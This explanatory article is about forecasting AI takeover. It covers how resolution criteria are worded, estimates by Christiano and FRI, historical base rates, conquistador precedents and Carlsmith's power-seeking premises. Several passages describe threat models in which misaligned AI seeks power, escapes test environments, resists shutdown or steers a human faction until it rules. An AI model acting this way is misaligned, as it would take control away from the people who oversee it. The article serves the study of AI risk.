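# Forecasting whether a misaligned AGI takes over the world before a stated deadline

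## What the question asks

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies aim to build one. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens in the world and people can no longer stop or correct them, whether or not people survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales summarizes why some researchers think misalignment could lead to takeover. They expect some AI systems to choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so such systems may seek a lot of them, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include respect for people. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek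 power insatiably.

Experts disagree widely about how seriously to take the existential threat from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on AI, has called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton think it is real enough to warn about. Forecasters have tried to estimate its probability by specific dates, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people use the same name for different questions.

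### A sample wording, term by term

The question "Will a misaligned AGI take over the world before 1 January 2030?" leaves open which system counts, whose intentions matter, how much control is enough and who decides afterwards. Two people with identical expectations about the next few years could therefore give it very different probabilities. Forecasters close such gaps with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves yes or no. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call writing these rules "operationalization" and aim to leave no room for later dispute. Their question writers compared several drafts of each question and looked for cases where a draft would resolve yes although the event had not happened, or no although it had.

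The question needs a threshold for what counts as "AGI". The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for analyses of AI risk, asked entrants to imagine cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour. This test is stricter than one that covers only intellectual work, because it includes price and, on a natural reading, manual jobs. A system could pass the looser test years before the stricter one. The singular "an AGI" is also a problem, because Bales allows for a takeover by many cooperating systems, each better than people in a different field. Some question writers use an existing threshold. A draft question in *Request for comments on AI-related prediction market ideas* uses the AGI criteria of Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, and is cancelled if no system meets them by 2050. Other question writers drop the term and ask about "AI" of any kind.

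The word "misaligned" has to distinguish a system that acts on its own goals from people who use a system to seize power. Bales does not count a coup by a human group with AI help as takeover, though he regards it as another way for humanity to lose power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a loss of control "unintentional" if no human meant it to happen, whatever the AI was trying to do. The distinction is hard to turn into a rule. One attempt is the question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* on Manifold, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in possible outcomes. Its criteria require that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and they exclude incidents in which operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Read literally, that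 exclusion would rule out a central case, in which a developer publishes warnings about takeover, continues anyway and loses control.

The opposite error is to count misuse as takeover. FRI's extinction question requires only that AI be a direct or proximate cause, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. A virus that a terrorist group designed with an obedient AI system could meet that requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised the same case in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* and asked whether it would count.

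"Take over" is the hardest term to define. Much of the literature instead uses "loss of control", which is much broader. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it to mean that advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", either because people passively handed control over or because the systems actively undermined it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects published definitions and finds that some concern control while others concern only human oversight, which is a weaker condition. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date"; a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically qualifies. The same paper reports a scale by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that runs from "deviation", where harm stays below national consequences,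 through "bounded" loss of control, where containment is difficult but possible, to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Only the last comes close to takeover. News that an AI agent escaped its test environment may therefore be evidence about the risk, but it does not settle the sample question.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, as when a company cannot steer one of its systems but can still switch it off. Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can get them to do what they otherwise would not. Under incapacitation, people can no longer feed and house themselves or build a flourishing life. Under disenfranchisement, humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions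 that shape civilisation. Takeover as used here is closest to disenfranchisement, and people might live comfortably under it. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such power speculative. A forecaster who also counts less radical forms as takeover should therefore give it a higher probability.

A takeover also need not happen on a particular date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which AI replaces human labour and thinking step by step, until voting and consumer choice no longer steer the economy or the state, without any system having to seize power. If that process began in 2027 and ended in 2040, a judge might find no single day on which to change the answer from no to yes.

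Question writers can avoid this vagueness by setting numerical thresholds. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which uses criteria from FRI's study, resolves yes if any of five events occurs. In one, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. In another, they keep at least 1% of a country's population from a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year. A judge could check these criteria, but a faulty fraud filter at a few large banks might be enough to meet the second. A commenter also objected that most people would take the phrase to mean something like an AI taking over a national government. The low bar makes sense for FRI's purpose, which was to define a warning sign of later catastrophe, but it would be far too easy to meet as a measure of takeover.

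Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. The usual standard is "credible sources", which works for frozen bank accounts but less well for a takeover, after which AI systems might control the sources. *Long list of AI questions* assigns some judgments to a "resolution council", a panel whose best estimate counts as the answer. The creator of another question on Manifold plans to settle it in 2100 by polling philosophers, superforecasters (generalist forecasters with top records on short-range questions), AI professionals and superintelligences. A panel can handle a doubtful case, such as AI systems running one country's government while the rest of the world carries on as before. After a complete takeover, there may be no independent panel, and a bet on the outcome may never pay out, which affects how traders price it.

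### Takeover, extinction and catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans, although forecasters often use a population threshold instead, such as the one in FRI's question, a world population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends. Global catastrophe is measured by deaths alone, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) defines it as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years.

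Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, and it also meets the threshold of killing 10% of humanity. A takeover could involve any of these events, but each could also happen without one. AI systems could take over and leave billions of people alive, while a pandemic that people designed with AI help could kill a tenth of humanity without bringing down any government. Bales notes that the risks are still connected, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many important decisions, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

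Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, published separate estimates for these events in 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of this, 11 points were for deaths because of a takeover and 9 for deaths for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. His estimate for the broadest outcome, that humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future within the same ten years, was 46%.

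The 22% and the 20% cannot simply be added, since the 11 points for deadly takeovers sit in both. The chance of a takeover or mass death, or both, is

22% + 20% − 11% = 31%.

Another 15 points for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, bring the total to 46%. The share of takeovers that kill most people could be higher than the half obtained by dividing 11 by 22 because, as a reader pointed out, the deaths had a ten-year limit and the takeovers had none. Christiano answered that he put almost all the takeover risk within the ten years and that his views were too imprecise for the distinction to matter. He had already warned that the figures deserved about half a significant digit, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Someone else objected to the widest category because a future could be neither good nor irreversibly lost. For example, an immortal dictator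 with AI support might ruin the world for a thousand years but not permanently.

Headlines usually drop these distinctions. On a podcast that spring, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's article *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted him correctly, but its title gave only the upper figure and called the event an "apocalypse".

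A forecasting platform can prevent double counting by making people divide 100% among mutually exclusive outcomes. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) does this for 2050, with "AI-Dystopia" and "Paperclipalypse" as separate outcomes.

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Josh Rosenberg of FRI explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that the term covered extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant annual world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million, for at least a million continuous years, beginning before 2100. This definition leaves out an AI takeover that causes neither extinction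 nor such a collapse.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that FRI's definition covered only around a quarter of the probability he gave to existential catastrophe from AI takeover. He saw little reason for the economy to collapse. In the kind of takeover he considers typical, AI makes output grow enormously, and the systems in power keep some humans alive. They might kill billions while taking over and leave the survivors a billionth of all resources. They might also ally with a powerful country and gather influence until killing anyone was pointless. FRI's definition excludes both scenarios. Someone who shared Greenblatt's view and gave FRI's event a 5% chance would have to put existential catastrophe from takeover at about 20%.

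Rosenberg defended the narrower definition on practical grounds. The team had wanted one closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Advisers who worried about AI risk thought the narrower version would cover enough. As a check, FRI had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, and the median worried participant gave 32%, against 20% for existential catastrophe. Greenblatt's figure of a quarter is one person's estimate, but the check addresses only part of his objection, because it covers mass killings that leave survivors and not a takeover in which few people die.

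Greenblatt suggested a different test, which counts AI systems as in control if they could easily kill or torture humans should they want to. The systems must also be either ones that nobody intended as humanity's successors or intended successors that turned out importantly misaligned. This test is much closer to what people mean by takeover, but a judge would have to decide whether the systems had this ability without seeing them use it. Rosenberg welcomed the suggestion for future questions.

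### Probabilities and conditions

A probability expresses how likely an event is, from 0% for impossible to 100% for certain. It can be right even when nobody can predict the outcome. Metaculus' *FAQ* contrasts the timing of an eclipse, which astronomers can predict almost with certainty, with a coin flip, where the best anyone can do is 50%. Odds give the same information in the form of a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and Christiano's 22% is roughly 1 to 3.5.

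A base rate is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. If 30 of the last 200 trains on a line ran late, the base rate of delay is 15%. A prior is the probability a person holds before looking at a particular piece of evidence. A traveller might take the 15% as a prior, then raise their estimate after seeing snow on the tracks. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so one forecast of one takeover cannot show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain.

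A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for infection. Vaccination halves a person's risk from 10% to 5%, and known exposure then multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%. Christiano gave an unconditional estimate of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, which took into account people's efforts to prevent it. Assuming no such effort, he put it at about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent to imagine.

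Conditional questions also differ in which event they take as given. Forecasters on the 2018 Metaculus question estimate the chance that AI caused a global catastrophe, given that one has happened. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), they estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, reduces the population by 95% or more. Neither estimate gives the chance that an AI catastrophe happens.

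lbiii (2024) posted an unconditional question about AI and human extinction on the same site, while *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) tied the date to the arrival of AGI. A news report could present the forecast from either question, Christiano's takeover figure, or FRI's as "the chance that AI destroys humanity".

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
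| Christiano, in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* | AI takeover, whether or not people survive | None | None in the wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-caused existential catastrophe: extinction or unrecoverable collapse | None | By 2100 |
| lbiii | AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 | None | Before 2100 |
| will_aldred | Humans are extinct; the title names no cause | AGI has arrived | Five years after AGI |

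## Base rates from history

No AI system has taken over the world, so forecasters who want a base rate have to take it from past events that resemble a takeover in some respect, then adjust for how AI differs. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff does this for AGI that surpasses people, and he knew of no earlier attempt. He cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate. That finding comes from questions whose answers people could later observe, and it may not apply to an event without precedent.

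Freitas-Groff uses six classes of past cases to estimate the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction and the share of resources otherwise available to people that AGI will control. Extinction is narrower than takeover, and the resource share isn't a probability. For some classes, he can estimate only one of these quantities.

### Six classes of past cases

Freitas-Groff's averages give the most weight to species that arrived with abilities their neighbours lacked. People who worry about AI often use this comparison. Nick Bostrom, for instance, points out in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached them, as did 67% of the genera, the next larger grouping. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, however, no other ape has driven anything extinct. He therefore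 also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives about 6%, and separately by 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. He also includes invasive mammals, whose effect is much smaller. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

These extinctions took thousands of years, so he also has to decide how fast an AI would act. He combines two ways of measuring time. The first measures it by computation, so fifty years of superhuman AI can contain as much thinking as humanity did before the megafauna disappeared. The second uses calendar years, and there he assumes that a species like ours causes no extinctions in its first fifty years.

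Freitas-Groff gives the next most weight to the class of proposed causes of human extinction for which data exist. It includes asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change and biological attacks. Extending the pattern of past death tolls from biological attacks up to eight billion gives an estimate of about 1 in 90,000 a year for bioterrorism, the highest figure in the class. Freitas-Groff expects the class to be too low a benchmark for AI because killing everyone by accident is difficult, and an agent with a reason to do it might find it easier. Survivorship may also lower the figures, since people can only study the natural risks of a planet on which they have survived for a long time. But scientists have vetted these threats more thoroughly than they have vetted superhuman AI, which could make the benchmark too high.

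Governments and corporations combine many minds, so in a loose sense they are already more intelligent than any individual, and they control a large share of resources. American government spending equals 44% of the country's output, governments employ 18% of workers in the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. But these organisations consist of people, who often hand over resources willingly, and it is hard to separate an organisation's property from its members'.

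He estimates two base rates from earlier inventions. The first is how often technologies that might have looked like extinction threats caused extinction, which has never happened. The second is how often inventions that might have transformed the world did so on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution.

AI systems to date are the least informative reference class for extinction. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and used each to estimate the probability of an incident with eight billion deaths. None of the fits passed a statistical test, which is unsurprising with a few dozen deadly incidents at most. The results also depend heavily on the unit of counting. Only 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had a reported "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted national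 or global interests. But if history ran again with the same number of companies and the same independent risk for each, the chance of at least one such incident would be 99%. For AI's share of the economy, he extrapolates estimates of automation that consultants and bankers published in 2017 and 2023.

Finally, he looks at product defects. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of American car models within fifty years of production, and drug companies withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons. A recall is far less serious than extinction, and he includes these figures only because some people believe that any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic. His low-end figure is the chance that a defect kills a particular user, which is about one in five billion for contaminated meat.

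The table gives his results for the first fifty years. Its last two columns hold two kinds of average, which can differ enormously.

| Class | What he estimates | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Extinction | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions | Extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
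| AI systems to date | Extinction | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Newly capable species | Share of resources | Near 0–50% | 6.0% | 0.01% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources | 4.7–50% | 20% | 29% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance of transforming the world | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| AI systems to date | Share of the economy | 34–69% | 30.5% | 56% |

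The printed geometric mean for deaths from AI and arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy fall outside their own ranges, so both rows need extra caution.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's prior for AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of roughly 0.03% to 4%. His prior for AGI control over current human resources ranges from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough, encourages readers to adjust the numbers, and expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall between the two ranges. Several of his fifty-year figures start when superhuman AI arrives, so an AI that arrived in 2050 would have only twenty of those years before 2070. A forecast for an earlier deadline has to allow for the chance that no such system will exist by then.

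### A share of resources is not a probability

The "5% to 60%" range describes AI's expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover. Similarly, the 20% for governments and corporations means that they control about a fifth of all resources, not that there is a 20% chance of a corporate takeover of the world. An expected AI share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to hold a fifth of all resources, or that it has a one in five chance of holding everything and a four in five chance of holding nothing.

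AI's expected share of resources puts an upper limit on the probability of a takeover. Suppose a takeover requires AI to control at least 90% of resources. A 40% chance of that would make the expected share at least 40% × 90% = 36%. In general, if the expected share is *m* and the threshold is *t*, the probability of reaching the threshold is at most *m*/*t*. Freitas-Groff's highest mean is 26%, which gives an upper limit of 26% ÷ 90%, or about 29%. The expected share doesn't give a useful lower limit, because it could be 26% even if AI had no chance of reaching 90%.

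Freitas-Groff's range of 5% to 60% is better evidence that AI will matter than that people will lose control of it. When a reader asked about the loss of human autonomy, he explained that the range measures how much of civilisation's future value depends on what AI systems do, and that people might still decide what the systems do. Even a very large share therefore need not mean a takeover. AI systems could run most of the economy on people's instructions, much as software already executes most bank transfers. For earlier inventions, he uses the probability that an invention transforms the world instead of a share, and the steam engine transformed the world without controlling any of it.

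### Estimating from zero past cases

Human extinction has never happened, and yet the class of earlier inventions gives it a probability of up to 6%. The number comes from a standard formula for estimating a rate from few observations. It starts with a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of an unknown rate between 0 and 1 is. Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior. Its mean is 50%, but it puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. After *k* events in *n* trials, the distribution becomes Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5), and its mean is

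(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

In effect, the forecaster adds half an event and half a non-event to the record. With no extinctions, *k* is 0 and the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven threatening inventions without an extinction give 0.5/8, or 6.25%. Eighty-one such inventions give 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

The ends of his range come from roughly those two numbers of trials. He got the larger number by counting every invention on a historical timeline for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. Grouping the same inventions into distinct categories leaves about nine, for an estimate of 5%. For the smallest number, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have looked that dangerous. The tenfold difference between 0.6% and 6% therefore comes from how past technologies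 are counted, not from evidence about AI. Listing gunpowder, dynamite and the machine gun separately gives a lower risk than counting them once as "weapons".

The choice of prior matters less. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the formula becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 11% for seven trials and 1.2% for 81, about twice the earlier estimates.

Seven trials without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. Freitas-Groff calculates the rate *p* at which *n* trials would have only a 1% chance of passing without one, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01. The answer is 48% for seven inventions and 5.5% for 81. He treats these as upper bounds, and even the estimates of 0.6% to 6% seem too high to him, because the formula leaves out everything else people know, including that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

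Each of the past 200,000 years of human survival can also be counted as a trial. The formula then gives 0.5/200,001, or about 1 in 400,000 a year, and about 1 in 8,000 over fifty years. This is 50 to 500 times lower than the estimates from inventions, even though the formula and the number of extinctions are the same. Counting years makes more sense for asteroids, which could have struck at any time, than for AGI, which could not have existed for most of that period.

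Some critics of AI forecasts say that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that estimates should start there. Humans have indeed never gone extinct, but a forecaster who starts at exactly 0% can never revise the estimate, because zero multiplied by any strength of evidence is still zero. The same reasoning would have put the chance of a nuclear attack on a city at zero in July 1945. People also could not have observed any other count, because an extinction would leave no one to record it. The critics are right that a history without extinctions should lower the estimate, but how much it does depends on how many past cases resembled this one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that no suitable reference class exists.

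### Catastrophes that did happen

A forecaster can avoid estimating a rate from zero past cases by choosing an outcome less extreme than extinction. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compiles wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists. He divides each death toll by the world population at the time and finds 17 events, all wars, famines or epidemics, that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

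Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity. No event since 1500 reached that level, so he extrapolated from events that killed at least 1%. He noticed that their frequency falls roughly in proportion as the death toll rises, so an event with ten times the toll should be ten times rarer. Only two events on his list passed 10%: the Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15% of humanity from 541, and the Black Death, which killed about 27% from 1346. Two events in 2,000 years would be 0.1% a year, which is within a factor of two of his estimate. A rate of 0.2% a year gives about a 5% chance over 25 years.

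The same curve gives an absurd result when extended to extinction. It puts the frequency of events that kill everyone at 0.02% a year, so humanity would have gone extinct about 40 times in 200,000 years. The pattern must stop holding at some death rate above that of the Black Death, but the data do not show where.

Many historical death tolls are guesswork, and the apparent increase in catastrophes in the 1500s and again in the 1900s probably reflects better records. The world has been unusually calm since about 1960, which might be a lasting effect of better food production or just luck. The larger problem for forecasting takeover is that the list measures deaths rather than control.

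Steinhardt thinks the list is still useful because it shows what large catastrophes have in common. No new technology has caused one by his definition, so being a new technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate. Past disasters came from natural events that were already large, from organisms that copied themselves among victims with no defences, and from coordinated groups of people who wanted land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could train them to coordinate in larger groups than people can. In the published version of the essay, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he uses historical data to estimate a 5% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgment.

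### Past seizures of control

In other cases, a newcomer did take control. The closest biological example may be the other human species. A reader of Freitas-Groff's study argued that people facing AGI would resemble Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* more than mammoths facing hunters, because AI systems would compete with people for the same place in the world. Freitas-Groff had looked into this comparison but left it out because the rate was too unclear. He thought that one of about 18 species in the human genus, the Neanderthals, might have gone extinct because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. He thought the evidence about *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, was rough, and the best paper he found attributed most of the extinctions to climate change.

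The cause of the other human species' disappearance is disputed. The reader recalled that some scholars had once blamed climate change for the loss of the megafauna as well, an explanation that has since lost much of its support. Freitas-Groff accepted that humans killed off the megafauna but did not know whether they also killed off the other human species, most of which disappeared much earlier. He also excluded species that vanished by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*. That makes sense for extinction, but a forecaster interested in takeover might want to include them. No other human species holds any power today, and by that measure *Homo sapiens* displaced every one that survived long enough to meet it. A forecaster would still need to know whether *Homo sapiens* drove them out or moved in after climate change had.

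Megafauna extinctions give better evidence about what makes a newcomer dangerous. According to Freitas-Groff, 62–80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Steinhardt adds that predators rarely exterminate their prey, because their own numbers collapse when food runs short. Humans escaped this limit by eating many different things, so they could hunt one species to extinction and live on the rest. The analogy suggests asking whether AI systems could manage without people. An AI that relies on human workers for electricity and replacement chips would face the same kind of limit as an ordinary predator.

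Human history has more cases, and in these both sides are human. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how small groups of Europeans conquered large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had. Francisco Pizarro took the Inca empire after kidnapping its emperor, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was responding to people who thought that, to take over, an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. He argues that the invaders won because they had somewhat better technology and much more experience of this kind of campaign, and because they persuaded local people to fight for them. An AI might likewise advise one human faction until that faction won and the AI was effectively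 in charge.

The most popular objection among readers was that smallpox and other European diseases had devastated American societies, so the conquerors attacked states that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a 90% loss of strength would leave the invaders badly outnumbered. One critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses nearly all of its ability to organise, so its power falls by far more than 90%. Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology, particularly horses, which Inca armies took years to learn to fight. Afonso's case is also a weaker example of takeover because he captured trading ports more than civilisations. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI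 Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

Kokotajlo's argument works as a reply to the claim that a small force cannot take over a large one, since a few examples are enough to refute a claim of impossibility. But it doesn't supply a base rate, which would require counting every small, better-equipped expedition, including those that drowned, starved, lost or never attempted conquest. Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, arguing that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be coincidence. But their shared origin also means that the three are not independent, and they may amount to a single case, early modern Iberia. Another reader suggested Japan in the 1850s as an opposing case. Japan faced Western powers with far better technology, modernised quickly and kept its independence.

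Another example from the discussion is closer to misalignment, because an agent ignored his instructions and took over a state. The East India Company sent Robert Clive to Bengal to set up a modest trading post and told him to stay out of local politics. Clive instead conspired with the commander of the local ruler's army, who changed sides at the Battle of Plassey, and the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company had little reason to stop Clive, since he acted for its profit as well as his own.

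### Choosing a class

A forecaster can class AGI as a more capable agent arriving among less capable ones or as the subject of a predicted apocalypse. The first class includes the arrival of humans among mammoths and of the Spanish among the Aztecs, and it suggests a high risk. The second includes past predictions of the end of the world, all of which have been wrong. If a forecaster found 500 such predictions, the formula for zero events would give a probability of 0.1%. Both descriptions of AGI are accurate, so no fact about AGI settles which class to use. This is the reference class problem, and an argument in which each side keeps citing its preferred class is called "reference class tennis".

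Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not decisive. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing several shows what a person has to believe to reach a given probability. The only individual class in his study with an extinction rate well above 50% is megafauna after the arrival of humans, so anyone who starts at 60% has to explain why AGI resembles humans rather than apes, invasive rats or inventions. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people use the outside view to end conversations, and Freitas-Groff replies that they should use it to start them.

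The two opposing classes also measure different things. The record of failed prophecies shows how far to trust people who announce a catastrophe, while the fate of less capable species shows what may happen if they are right and a more capable agent appears. A forecaster can reasonably combine a low number from the first with a high number from the second. In an invented example, a 10% chance that such an agent will appear and act against people, and a 50% chance that it would then win, give a 5% chance of takeover.

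Another response is to average the classes' estimates, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event's chance at 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product (or the *n*th root for *n* estimates), converted back into a probability. Here the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so their product is 1/891, its square root is about 1/30, and the probability is 3.2%.

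The gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds widens as the estimates move further apart. Suppose one surveyor says that a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean is about one in three million, which is far too low if each surveyor is equally likely to be right. The arithmetic mean, 25%, is correct in that case. In tests on large sets of human forecasts, however, the geometric mean has done better, because each forecast already reflects a good deal of evidence.

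In Freitas-Groff's study, the arithmetic mean across the extinction classes is 3.75% over fifty years and the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. He reports these as the two ends of his "mean", and the gap between them comes entirely from the method of averaging. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with the next smallest estimate in its class. A very small and rather arbitrary number can therefore still lower the average a great deal.

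A reference class, unlike a well-informed forecaster, reflects only its own record. A record of meat recalls, for example, contains nothing about the megafauna. The forecaster therefore has to judge which record is the right guide. That favours an arithmetic mean, with each class weighted by the probability that it is the right one. But this mean is very sensitive to its highest entry. Giving the megafauna figure of 67% a weight of one in ten produces an estimate of at least 6.7%, even if the rate in every other class is zero, so the forecaster must defend that weight by argument.

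## Multiplying the steps to a takeover

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a takeover without a reference class. They list the conditions that would all have to hold, give each one a probability, and multiply. For three conditions, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying probabilities this way is valid for any events, so disputes about the method are about which conditions to include and what probabilities to give them.

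Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He released a draft in April 2021.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns "APS systems", which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to plan and act toward its objectives. A strategically aware system models the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people, and could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it resisted being turned off. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, doesn't qualify because it plans its moves but has no model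 of anything beyond the board. Carlsmith chose a threshold lower than AGI, and he accepts that some APS systems might be too weak to threaten anyone.

He then gave probabilities for six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The short names in the table come from the survey that the report's reviewers later filled in.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability of all premises so far |
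|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
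| Disempowerment | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For timelines, Carlsmith relied on his own view of AI progress and on several forecasts by colleagues, and he thought anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident". For incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want AI to do, and he thought they might also emerge as by-products of training. He gave a 20% probability to a world in which collections of specialised systems do the work and no APS system matters much.

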